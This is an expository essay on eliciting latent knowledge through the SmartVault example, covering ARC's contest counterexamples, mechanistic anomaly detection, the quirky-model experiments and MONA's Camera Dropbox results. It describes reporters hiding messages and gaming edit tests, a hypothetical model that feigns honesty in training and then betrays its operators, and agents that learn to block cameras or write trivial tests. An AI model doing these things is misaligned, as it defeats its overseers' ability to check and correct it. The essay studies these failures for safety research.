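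**Usefulness to a second AI.** A human simulator gives the same answer about two vaults with identical footage, so some entrants suggested rewarding answers that vary with the predictor's state. A bad reporter can earn that reward by using the state as a source of random numbers to pick any story consistent with the footage. The better version rewards answers that help a second AI, for instance in guessing the predictor's activations. Random stories are hard to decode, so they shouldn't help much.

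But an answer can carry a hidden message. If a reporter can word each answer in two ways, a hundred answers can carry a hundred bits unrelated to their meaning. Even if the operators allow only "yes" and "no" and require the answers to be consistent, the reporter could hide its message in answers about facts that the footage leaves open, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The operators could drop irrelevant questions like that one, but when tampering is possible, the footage also leaves open whether tampering has happened, so a reporter might say "tampered" or "not tampered" depending on the message it is sending.

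**Continuity.** The operators could penalise a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the predictor's state has barely changed. Suppose a robber puts up a screen showing the diamond, taking one second on the first attempt and halving the time on each attempt after that. By the tenth, the screen goes up in about two thousandths of a second, between two camera frames. The human simulator reports that the diamond is gone in the first nine attempts and safe in the tenth, while the direct translator reports that it is gone in all ten.

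This works only if small changes in the state mean small changes in the world. A predictor that describes the world in sentences can reverse a fact by inserting "not", which forces a large change in the direct translator's answer. Requiring the predictor to use a smoother description may not help, because the world itself isn't always smooth. A slight change in a ball's speed can determine which side of an edge it falls on, and so where it is a few seconds later.

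**Compression of the state.** Another idea is to compress the predictor's state into a short summary from which a reporter can answer many questions but can't reconstruct the footage. The human simulator needs the footage, so losing it should hurt the simulator more than the honest reporter. But the compressor can simulate a person before it writes the summary, work out which answers that person would consider likely, and give those answers the shortest codes. Such a summary can be even shorter than one made for honest translation, because it leaves out everything that means nothing to a person. Done naively, this would require listing every possible world, and ARC wasn't sure that any feasible method exists.

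Several entrants limited the reporter to a few of the predictor's activations. If the reporter can choose which ones to read, the proposal fails again in the case of the careful robber, because working out what the person will believe may take fewer activations than working out what happened. If the operators choose the activations in advance, the reporter may miss the answer, because a predictor that keeps a running list of facts needn't store any fact in a fixed place.

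**A chain of reporters.** The operators could start with a simple predictor, for which honest translation is easy, and adapt its reporter in small steps as the predictor grows. Many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a system trained to be honest early will stay honest because becoming dishonest would take a bigger update. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that adds a new way of modelling the world, such as representing moving objects as well as individual cells in the Game of Life. Even if the new model has little weight at first, translating it honestly requires a complete new set of definitions. It may be easier for training to add a human simulator for that part, in which case the reporter would translate only some of the predictor's knowledge honestly.

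Entrants also proposed an early method similar to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. They would label each answer with how careful the evaluator was, then ask for the answer of an evaluator more careful than any in the data. The Alignment Research Center worried, much as that paper does, about how a model would treat a label describing more care than any real evaluator could have taken.

### Changing the predictor's state to test the reporter

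Abram Demski proposed testing a reporter on invented situations. In the Alignment Research Center's description of the test, the reporter first says that the diamond is in the vault. The operators then search for the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter say it isn't. They rerun the part of the predictor's computation that depends on the change, ask the reporter other questions, and have a person judge whether the new answers make sense together.

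For a direct translator, a small change might make the robber's drill last a little longer. The predictor then works out the rest of the theft, and the answers describe it. A human simulator's answer depends on the footage, so the smallest change may just erase the diamond from the picture, with no thief or open door to explain the loss. The method is attractive because the questioner chose the change and so knows something that no camera shows. A reporter that only imitates someone watching the footage lacks that information.

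A bad reporter can score well by treating part of the predictor's state as a place to read instructions. Normally it ignores that part and simulates the person. If the search writes "pretend the diamond is gone" there, the reporter answers as the person would if told to imagine that. Writing this instruction is a smaller change than staging a realistic theft, so the search will choose it, and the reporter's answers will all be consistent. ARC also doubts that the operators could make clean changes if each answer depends on values scattered throughout the predictor.

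The second doubt can be tested experimentally. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, tested whether someone can edit the internal state of a trained model as they would edit a simulator's. They trained small neural networks, of about 25 million parameters each, to predict what comes next in two artificial worlds. One was the board game Othello, in which players flip each other's tokens. The other, Rayworld, has two discs moving in a plane, which the model receives only as a strip of brightness values along a fan of rays.

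The researchers trained probes to read the state of the world from the model's activations. They then edited the activations so that a probe read something different, such as a token of the other colour or a disc in another place, and checked whether the model's prediction changed to match. They also tried an "inverse map", which skips the probe and converts a description of the desired world directly into activations. In the table, a reading score of 1 is perfect. Editing scores range from −1 (the prediction still fits the original world) to +1 (it fits the edited one).

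| World | Reading score (linear probe) | Editing with the linear probe | Editing with a more flexible probe | Editing with the inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Othello with a simpler placement rule | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| The same, without flipping | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Rayworld with 128 rays | 0.872 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |

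Brodjian and colleagues count an edit as successful if it scores at least +0.4 and reduces the error in the whole prediction by at least a quarter. Every method succeeded in standard Othello. In Rayworld, editing with the probes failed even though the probes read the discs' positions well. After some edits, the linear probe's output matched the intended position exactly, yet the predicted frame hardly changed.

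So an accurate reporter for Rayworld could fail Demski's test, because changing the reporter's answer wouldn't change the forecast. The inverse map did change the forecast, but apparently by inserting a partly drawn version of the next frame. In the vault, the equivalent would be inserting an empty pedestal into the forecast, which wouldn't show where the predictor tracks the diamond.

The researchers' explanation is that a model can predict perfectly by keeping only the smallest summary of the past that still gives the best predictions, and that summary may leave out distinctions that a simulator would keep. They then changed Rayworld so that each frame came from a different viewpoint, and gave the model that viewpoint only after its internal state was fixed. With 8 rays, one probe-based score rose from +0.21 to +0.55 and the other from −0.07 to +0.42. The gain was smaller with 128 rays,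 and it disappeared when the model had access to the whole history while drawing the frame.

So it might help to train the vault's predictor to forecast what cameras would show from many positions, even if the owner plans to watch only one. But the same theory implies that if no future footage from any position could distinguish the diamond from a fake, training wouldn't lead the predictor to record which one was there. Brodjian and colleagues edited only one step at a time, and they trained their probes using the true state of every world, which the vault's owner doesn't have for the cases that matter. Their experiments also didn't test the noticeboard trick, because nothing in them rewarded a probe for passing the test dishonestly.

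### Which counterexamples are cheap

Nearly all of these counterexamples assume that honest translation is much longer or slower than simulating a person, and some assume very little else. A reporter can always use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers, and it can nearly always hide messages in its choice of words. The Alignment Research Center considered such tricks so readily available to a reporter that it gave only honourable mentions to proposals they could defeat. The careful robber counterexample also needs fairly few other assumptions, because a robber who plans well would make sure of the cover-up before committing the crime.

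Other counterexamples require further assumptions. Hiding messages in consistent yes-or-no answers requires an efficient way to encode information in a plausible story about the world. The counterexample to compression requires a feasible shortcut to an otherwise impossible calculation. ARC called both extra pessimistic assumptions and awarded prizes to the proposals it could counter only by making them. It did the same for the assumptions that a predictor could be huge but short to describe, and that a middle-sized model could identify exactly which inconsistencies a bad reporter must hide.

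ARC published a list of nine such features and asked that new proposals work even if all nine hold. Entrants could instead argue that some of the features were impossible or contradicted each other. Real predictors may not have all nine. The probes in the previous section are tiny compared with the models they are applied to, so at least some honest translation takes little computation today, though mostly for human concepts that the models also represent.

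### The forecasts of 2021

Christiano gave a roughly 50% chance that a worst-case solution was possible, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change ARC's whole picture of the problem. He and his colleagues were also optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would be much closer to a solution, or would at least understand much better why one was so hard to find.

ARC has published neither a worst-case solution nor a proof that none exists, so the first forecast remains open. The impossibility result of Friedl and colleagues doesn't settle it, because that result covers feedback on behaviour alone and these penalties were meant to use more than behaviour. The second forecast is harder to score. The contest brought new tricks and counterexamples but no major advance, and by late 2022 ARC was working on a different approach. It described a new problem as central to its work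 on ELK, how to formalise the practice of treating quantities as unrelated until somebody finds a reason to connect them. ARC wanted this for judging explanations of a model's behaviour, but acknowledged in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* that it didn't yet have an adequate notion of "explanation". The new approach was a change of direction, but it is hard to call it the major progress that Christiano had in mind.

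The programme was still aspirational in 2026. The last step of the plan Winer describes is to train the model to lower the estimated probability that it will fail catastrophically. This is another training penalty, but this one depends on an estimate of what the model will do.

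## Checking whether the footage looks good for the usual reason

A reporter has to translate the predictor's computation into human terms such as "diamond" and "vault", and no penalty guarantees that the translation will be faithful. By November 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was working on a check that needs no translation, called mechanistic anomaly detection. The operators find out why the predictor normally forecasts a picture of the diamond, and for each new plan they test whether it forecasts the picture for the same reason. Christiano, who described the method for ARC that month, traced it to the approach that the original report considered its best candidate, which was to examine why a model's predictions are consistent.

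### From trusted footage to a verdict

The method has four steps:

1. The operators collect trusted data, in which they can rule out tampering, so that whenever the diamond appears on camera it is really there.
2. They search for an explanation of why the predictor so often forecasts a picture of the diamond in these cases.
3. When the forecast for a new plan shows the diamond, they test whether the same explanation accounts for it.
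4. If it doesn't, they reject the plan, however good the footage looks.

There is a lot to explain in step 2. A picture of a diamond is a complicated pattern of millions of pixels. Several cameras show the diamond from different angles, their views agree, and the diamond keeps its shape and position from one frame to the next. ARC wants an explanation of the forecast in terms of the predictor's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and inputs. Saying that training rewarded accurate forecasts isn't enough, because that would be equally true of an accurate forecast of looped footage.

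Suppose the predictor works roughly like a physics simulation. It usually predicts that each frame will look like the last because the diamond's atoms stay where they are and light reflects off the diamond into the lens. If a plan plays old footage on a loop, the predicted frames may exactly match those of an untouched diamond, but in the predictor's computation they come from a stored recording and no longer depend on where the atoms are. Since the usual explanation doesn't account for these frames, the operators can reject the plan without finding out what produced them.

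Christiano argues that even an atom-for-atom replica would fail the test. A diamond normally keeps its shape because the forces between its atoms hold them in place against small disturbances. Someone who swaps the diamond for a replica makes an enormous disturbance, engineered to leave the picture unchanged. Christiano suggests that if a robber could keep the diamond on camera for the normal reason, it might be fair to say that he hadn't stolen it.

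This method looks for unusual processing, while ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, so a strange plan can pass and an innocent-looking one can fail. A talk on ARC's approach, *Heuristic Arguments*, gives two reasons for not just looking for outliers among the network's activations. Some activations affect the model's behaviour much more than others, and the sign of a problem may be a combination of activations, such as the product of three. ARC hopes to find the features that explain why the model does well on trusted data and then look for outliers in those.

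### What counts as an explanation

Let $f(x)$ be a number computed from the forecast for case $x$, such as the probability that the diamond appears. On trusted data it varies around an average, $\mathbb{E}[f]$. For a new plan $x^*$, the operators want to know how much of the difference

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

comes from the causes that make $f$ vary on trusted data.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't expect a proof that a huge physical simulation will usually keep a diamond in place, because nobody is likely to find one. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the goal as combining mechanistic interpretability, which tries to understand what happens inside a network, with formal verification, which proves that a program behaves as it should. ARC's explanations would be mathematical and wouldn't have to be put into ordinary language.

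The kind it has in mind is a heuristic argument, which treats quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to connect them. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the camera shows the diamond in 90% of trusted cases, and that a pressure plate under the diamond registers the right weight in 90%. If the two were unrelated, both would look good in 81% of cases. In fact both look good in 90%. The difference is the covariance of the two readings:

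$$0.90 - 0.90 \times 0.90 = 0.09.$$

In the argument, the diamond explains this number. Both readings depend on whether the diamond is there, and a yes-or-no fact that is true 90% of the time has a variance of $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$.

One way to test such an argument is to use it to estimate a network's average behaviour from the weights alone, then run the network and compare. Winer adds the rule that the estimate must not assume unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour. In his example, each number up to $2^{30}$ (about a billion) scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If the scores of 1,000 checked numbers add up to 40, ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 0.04. Winer's estimator assumes that each unchecked number is equally likely to score +1 or −1, so it divides 40 by $2^{30}$ and gets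 about 0.00000004. The difference matters for AI because a model may behave well in every case that anyone tests but badly in others.

Christiano also proposed small test problems for the whole method. One uses the Game of Life, in which a pattern called a glider travels diagonally across the grid. One sensor watches the cell at (25, 25) and another watches (75, 75). In the trusted data, whenever the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has travelled between them. In the test case, two separate gliders happen to hit the sensors with the same timing. The method should flag this case even though the sensor readings are the same.

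### Several causes can be normal

A real predictor may forecast the diamond for many reasons. Even if the trusted data contain no tampering, the predictor may give tampering a small probability, and the best explanation will then include it. The Alignment Research Center proposes handling this with a worst-case test. The operators choose a small number $\varepsilon$ that they believe exceeds the combined share of all the bad causes. Any set of causes that accounts for at least $1 - \varepsilon$ of the diamond's appearances could then be the complete list of good causes, so a plan passes only if every such set accounts for its forecast.

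| Cause of the diamond's appearance (invented figures) | Share of trusted cases | Can a set leave it out if $\varepsilon = 0.001$? | Plan that relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | 0.9000 | No | Passes |
| A guard lifts the diamond to dust, then puts it back | 0.0990 | No | Passes |
| Builders move the diamond to a new pedestal | 0.0006 | Yes | Fails |
| A recording plays on a loop | 0.0004 | Yes | Fails |

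Rejecting the builders' plan is a false alarm. Christiano thinks such errors will be manageable, but gives an extreme example. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion and the diamond's appearance has a billion equally common causes, a set can leave out any one of them, so no plan that relies on a single cause can pass. The operators could make $\varepsilon$ smaller, which requires cleaner data, or ask the AI for plans that rely on the normal causes in roughly the normal proportions.

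The method also requires a natural way to divide up the causes. If an algorithm can divide them arbitrarily, it can always define a cause that covers only the new plan, leave that cause out and reject the plan.

### New defences can look like tampering

False alarms are a much bigger problem if the AI has to do something new. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases. The first time the vault stops a robber with a clever defence, the diamond will stay on camera for a reason the operators have never seen, and the check may flag the defence as readily as it would flag looped footage. In a comment on the Alignment Research Center's post, Vaniver objected that the important uses of AI typically involve doing something new. A safe cure for cancer, for example, has never existed before. The objection is strong because the owner wanted the SmartVault for its unfamiliar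 defences.

Christiano had already discussed the problem in the post. He argued that an AI limited to familiar mechanisms could still outperform people, because its plans could be beyond anyone's understanding as long as the diamond appeared on camera in the usual way. In some other uses of the method, it may be enough to flag a new situation and have people supervise it closely. But he put more hope in using two sensors to identify the diamond itself as the cause that matters.

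| Situation | Why the camera looks right | Why the pressure plate looks right | Where the two causes meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal the diamond | The diamond is there | The diamond is there | At the diamond |
| A new defence stops a robber | The diamond is there | The diamond is there | At the diamond |
| A robber tampers with both sensors | He plays a recording | He leaves an equal weight | At the robber |

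The operators would still look for an explanation that accounts for nearly all the agreement between the sensors in trusted data, which has to include the diamond as the reason they agree. The explanation must also account for each sensor's reading under the new plan. Among the explanations that meet these requirements, the operators choose the one that explains the least of the sensors' agreement under the new plan. If the plan uses a new defence, the explanation has to include how the defence keeps the diamond safe, and the diamond then explains the agreement. If the plan involves tampering, the explanation can include the robber's effect on each sensor but leave out the fact that he makes them agree. The agreement then goes unexplained, and the plan fails the check.

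The idea is clever and would remove the worst of the false alarms. It looks less secure if both readings pass through one computer, because the sensors then share a second cause. Christiano wrote that ARC had mostly set the idea aside until it knew how its explanations would work.

### Tampering that works in the usual way

The check can also pass a plan it should reject. For example, a crude predictor that forecasts a diamond for almost any plan would do so for the same reason whether the diamond was untouched or the footage was on a loop.

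An explanation can also be accurate but leave out something the owner cares about. For example, thieves could carry off the pedestal with the diamond on it and the camera still fixed in front, and light would still reflect off a stable arrangement of atoms into the lens. The check would catch this theft only if the explanation included facts about the vault, such as the wall behind the pedestal staying where it is.

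Christiano also hopes to use the method on AI systems that deceive people deliberately. He imagines a model that predicts video accurately during training because it expects to survive that way, then gives false predictions after deployment to help a robot rebellion. On trusted data, its answers vary because its beliefs vary, while its decision to be honest stays fixed. Later its answers vary because of what it wants people to believe, and the check might detect the change. But one could also explain all of the model's answers as whatever serves its goal. With an explanation that broad, the betrayal won't be an anomaly, while with a much narrower one, the check will flag harmless novelty again. Nobody has shown how to choose the right level of detail.

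### Finding the explanations

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center said there was a good chance that finding explanations would be impossible. Christiano was still optimistic about the approach. He had plausible ways to look for explanations, such as learning useful features and working backwards through the model from them. He also suspected that where those methods failed, training might be unable to produce an honest reporter even with correct labels, in which case no other approach would work either.

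*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the further difficulty that a search for explanations has limited capacity, and must devote enough of it to any scheming inside the model to explain that scheming reliably. But scheming doesn't have to affect the model's performance in training, and the search lacks the capacity to explain everything else that doesn't affect performance. In a comment on the post, someone who had returned to ARC wrote that by 2026 ARC had much clearer and bolder answers to most such questions.

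Another obstacle is that someone may be able to scramble a network's weights so thoroughly that no practical analysis of the finished network would reveal how it worked. Winer notes that most cryptographers believe programs can be scrambled so that reading the code reveals nothing useful beyond what running it would. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

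ARC narrowed its goal in 2025. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes the new one, which is to learn about a network's outputs more efficiently than by running it on random inputs. The first major result came in May 2026. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, describes a way to estimate the average output of a simple kind of network, the multilayer perceptron, without running it even once. The method begins with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates statistics such as the mean and variance for each layer in turn. The calculation is easy for a single unit. If its input $z$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and it outputs $\max(z, 0)$, its average output is

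$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\sigma.$$

Whole networks are harder because the units in a layer are not independent. But for wide networks, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows mathematically and experimentally that the method is substantially more efficient than sampling.

These networks have random weights, so they haven't learned anything. Hilton compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction, and expects that extending it to trained networks, the next step, will be much harder. The vault's predictor is a trained network, and someone would still have to turn an explanation of its average behaviour into a test for individual plans. Winer lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan and says ARC has mostly set it aside for now. He says nobody has yet turned the idea into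 a well-defined mathematical conjecture or provided serious evidence for it.

Christiano, who has returned to ARC as executive director, describes the wider programme in *Returning to ARC* (2026) as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding these explanations is tractable for neural networks, which he gives less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

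### Experiments with quirky language models

Other researchers have tested simpler versions of the method that don't need ARC's kind of explanation. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In addition problems, for example, a model given "Bob" accepts a sum as correct if its first digit is one too high. They trained eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, which gave 96 quirky models.

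The researchers first trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The best type of probe recovered 75% of the difference between Bob's mistaken answers and the model's knowledge of the truth. For anomaly detection, they combined the probes' outputs from every layer into a list of numbers $x$. They recorded the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of these lists on Alice's easy questions, then scored each new question by its distance from them:

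$$\sqrt{(x - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (x - \mu)}.$$

A large distance means that the model is processing the question in an unusual way. The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen hard Bob question scored higher than a randomly chosen hard Alice question. This measure, AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The best detectors averaged 0.95.

A detector could pass this test just by noticing that the name wasn't Alice. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) replaced the two names with 16 that signalled correct answers and 16 that signalled mistakes. The trusted data contained only easy questions with four of the names that signalled correct answers, and the test used hard questions with names the detectors had never seen. With the new names, a standard detector did better only on modular addition,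 and often did much worse on the other tasks. The table gives AUROC scores for four tasks on which both models had learned the quirky behaviour.

| Task | Mistral 7B, average detector | Mistral 7B, best detector | Llama 3.1 8B, average detector | Llama 3.1 8B, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
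| Sentiment of reviews | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

No detector worked on every model and task. Among detectors that learned only from trusted data, the best averaged 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama, the more capable model. Detectors that could also learn from unlabelled test questions reached 0.94 and 0.79, but that helps only an owner who can accept some tampering getting through first. Harmless novelty in the test data may have hurt detection on the science questions. By accident, more than 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted data and more than 99% were "false" in the test data, and on Mistral the detectors averaged 0.52.

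Most of these detectors look for unusual activations. A few come closer to ARC's idea by estimating how much each part of the network affects the answer. These were worse overall, but they sometimes did modestly better than chance where the others failed. Simple ways of combining the two kinds didn't improve the results. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may be useful when the stakes are low but need to improve before anyone relies on them when the stakes are high. The experiments don't show whether ARC's method would do better, because none of the detectors used an explanation of the model's behaviour.

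### Tools that read a model's internal activity

Other research groups have also found whole networks difficult to explain. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate practical problems. Anthropic's team made a similar change, which Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026).

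Reading internal activity isn't always the best way to find out what a model knows. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies that assumed the user was female but denied knowing the user's gender. In every setting, the most effective methods had the model complete a response the researchers had begun, which revealed the secret without reading the model's internal activity. This requires a model that answers in words, so it wouldn't work on a predictor that outputs only footage.

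Translating activations into text has made faster progress than explaining whole networks. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together. One describes an activation in words, the other tries to reconstruct it from the description, and training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used these descriptions to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and they confirmed their findings with other methods.

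The design closely resembles the proposal from ARC's contest to reward answers that help a second AI. The same worry about hidden messages applies, because nothing in the training explicitly rewards faithful descriptions. Still, the descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models the researchers tested. This is encouraging evidence about what training tends to produce, though it doesn't rule out hidden messages.

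Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations, because people may catch fewer problems by reading its outputs and written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The predictor writes out no reasoning, so the vault's owner would depend on reading its activations from the start, and researchers have far less experience doing this with video models than with language models. A warning from a monitor could give the owner a reason to reject a plan, but the absence of a warning wouldn't be enough reason to approve one.

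## Removing the planner's reason to tamper

Reporters, explanations and monitors are meant to catch a bad plan after the planner has found it. Some researchers would rather change the search so that it no longer favours tricks that fool the judge. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping an AI system to strategies that human experts understand. Better judges would widen that range, but perhaps not enough to cover everything the system can find.

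### How a planner gains by controlling the camera

*Agent Incentives* (2021) gives a test for whether a system could have a reason to influence something. Draw the system's decision, the score it maximises and everything relevant in between, with an arrow from each item to whatever it directly affects. The system can have an incentive to control an item only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that item, to the score. Two paths matter in the SmartVault:

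$$\text{plan} \to \text{diamond} \to \text{footage} \to \text{rating}$$

$$\text{plan} \to \text{camera} \to \text{footage} \to \text{rating}$$

The owner wants the planner to use only the first path. The second gives the planner an incentive to control the sensor, because it can gain by changing the reading without changing what has happened to the diamond. In the earlier example, 0.79 of the 0.99 expected rating for looping old footage came from the camera.

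Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, note that such a diagram can show that an incentive is absent but never that one is present, since an arrow means only that one thing may affect another. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, distinguishes influence that raises a system's score from influence that is a side effect. For example, a plan that fills a vault with smoke to stop a robber might also fog the camera lens, even though the fogging does not raise the plan's score. Removing the incentive therefore stops the search from favouring a plan for its tampering, but the chosen plan may still tamper as a side effect. The test also does not establish an agent's motives. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains that intention concerns why an agent chose its policy, whereas a control incentive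 concerns what the best policies stand to gain.

Changing how the score is calculated can remove the planner's reason to tamper. In an example from *Agent Incentives*, a system that recommends posts is scored on clicks, so it may gain by making users more emotional and easier to predict. If it is instead scored on the clicks predicted by a model of users' opinions, changing their actual opinions no longer helps. In the vault, plans are already judged by predicted footage, but the predictions include the effects of tampering. A similar fix would require predicting what an untouched camera would have shown, which raises the same difficulties as predicting footage from cameras nobody installed.

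### Allowing only plans people can follow

The simplest limit on planning is to reject any plan the judge doesn't understand. A judge who sees that a plan loops old footage can reject it, however good the footage looks. The planner still ranks the remaining plans by their predicted footage, so it still has an incentive to tamper, but a judge who understands the tampering plan would now have to approve it.

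Everitt and colleagues describe an extreme version. If a fixed rule for choosing actions reliably does the job, and the scorer can see every past action and observation, the scorer can reward the system only while it follows that rule, so tampering earns nothing. In their small grid world, where the job is to push a diamond into a goal area, the rewarded rule is to step up, step right and stop. But anyone who knows such a rule could program it directly, and an owner who knew how to protect the diamond wouldn't need a planner.

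A more practical owner would let the planner search among plans that people can check but wouldn't have thought of. This rules out every good plan that people can't follow. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this loss with Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder until they saw how well it worked, so a judge who insisted on understanding each move would have rejected it. This is why Christiano and colleagues expect somebody to use opaque planners anyway if they work well.

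That may be a good forecast of what people will do, but it is a weaker argument for opaque plans. The rules of Go determine exactly who has won, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. But the vault's owner can't tell whether a baffling plan with a high rating is brilliant or has fooled the camera.

A milder limit is to search less hard. Quantilization, which Taylor proposed in 2015, picks at random from a top-scoring fraction of the options instead of taking the best one. Suppose one in every 1,000 plans tampers successfully and those plans get the highest ratings. A full search always picks one of them, while a planner that chooses at random from the top tenth does so only 1% of the time. This makes tampering less likely but doesn't remove the incentive, because the tampering plans still have the best ratings. The owner also usually gets a less effective plan. Farquhar and colleagues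 add that it is hard to know how large the fraction should be.

### Approving one step at a time

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise its total reward over a whole sequence of actions. An early step that earns nothing can then be worthwhile because it sets up a large reward later, and disabling a camera is often that kind of step. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", leaves later rewards out of the calculation. In state $s$, the system picks

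$$a^* = \arg\max_a \big[\, r(s, a) + A(s, a) \,\big],$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward and $A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The system can still work towards distant goals, but only because the overseer looks ahead.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that looping old footage takes two steps, starting with unscrewing a panel behind the camera. Unscrewing the panel and locking the door both earn nothing now, but the first makes possible a rating of 0.99 and the second leads to a rating of 0.90. An ordinary planner therefore unscrews the panel. Under MONA, a judge who sees no use in unscrewing panels might give that step an approval of 0.1 and locking the door 0.8, even without suspecting a trick, so the system locks the door.

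Farquhar and colleagues use the path test to prove a corresponding result. When a MONA system chooses an action, it has an incentive to control the present state, the present reward and the overseer's approval, but no later state or reward. An ordinary system has an incentive to control all later states and rewards too.

### The Camera Dropbox experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in a small world called Camera Dropbox, adapted from an earlier design by Stuart Armstrong. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. It is supposed to push one box into the hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then get both boxes into the hole.

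The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. An agent that behaves as intended therefore scores a little under 1. One that blocks the camera and delivers both boxes scores at least

$$2 - 50 \times 0.01 = 1.50,$$

so tampering pays however long it takes. By the designers' own measure, which the agent never sees, the second box cancels out the first.

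The researchers based the overseer's approval on how valuable each position would be to an agent that behaved as intended. They varied how many steps ahead the trained agent optimised. With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent delivered one box and left the camera alone. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors, it performed well without tampering at some horizons.

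The result also held for neural networks trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training converged on blocking the camera, while MONA converged on the intended behaviour. MONA also retrained an agent that initially always blocked the camera, which took about as many steps as training from scratch. This suggests that MONA changes which behaviour training rewards, and doesn't just keep the agent from discovering that it can block the camera.

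This is a toy problem, and the approval came from a perfect solution, which the vault's owner doesn't have. A test with a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, used less complete feedback. The model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended only on whether they were correct, not on whether they were thorough. Ordinary training led the model to write the same trivial test ten times and then a program that returned a fixed answer. With the same rewards, MONA produced programs that scored lower on the model's own tests but higher on good tests that the researchers had held back.

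### What short horizons leave open

MONA doesn't stop tampering that takes a single step. If one command switches the camera to a recording and immediately earns a good rating, the system has as much reason to give that command as it would without MONA. The owner has to keep steps small enough to judge, which may mean very small steps for a very capable system. The system can also gain by misleading the overseer about its current step.

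A horizon of several steps improves performance, but then the method only makes long tampering plans less likely. In another version of Camera Dropbox, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the further ahead it could safely optimise. A real owner won't know how many steps the easiest way to tamper takes and would have to guess cautiously.

Farquhar and colleagues don't guarantee that a one-step horizon will prevent tampering. The system might stumble into a position from which tampering is easy, or it might have picked up goals that this training didn't reward. They think that finding a trick by accident is much less dangerous than searching for one. That seems right for elaborate tricks, but not for simple ones, such as a screen that happens to end up in front of a camera.

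MONA usually reduces performance somewhat. If the approval perfectly reflected long-term value, MONA would find the best possible policy. If the approval reflects how well an expert would do from each position, the resulting policy does at least as well as the expert, so MONA can outperform the people it learns from. But approval based on human foresight would hardly ever lead to a move that experts don't foresee, like AlphaGo's Move 37. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because monitoring could probably still catch tampering before it did catastrophic harm.

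### Why the approval can't come from the footage

The benefit would be lost if the vault's owner combined the two ideas by watching a forecast of what follows each step and approving the steps that lead to good footage. Farquhar and colleagues list ways of producing approval, from the overseer's own judgement to playing out the whole task in a simulator. They conclude that if the simulator is perfect and the AI chooses the later actions, the incentives are much the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The SmartVault's predictor is a simulator of this kind, so a step that leads to convincing false footage would get high approval.

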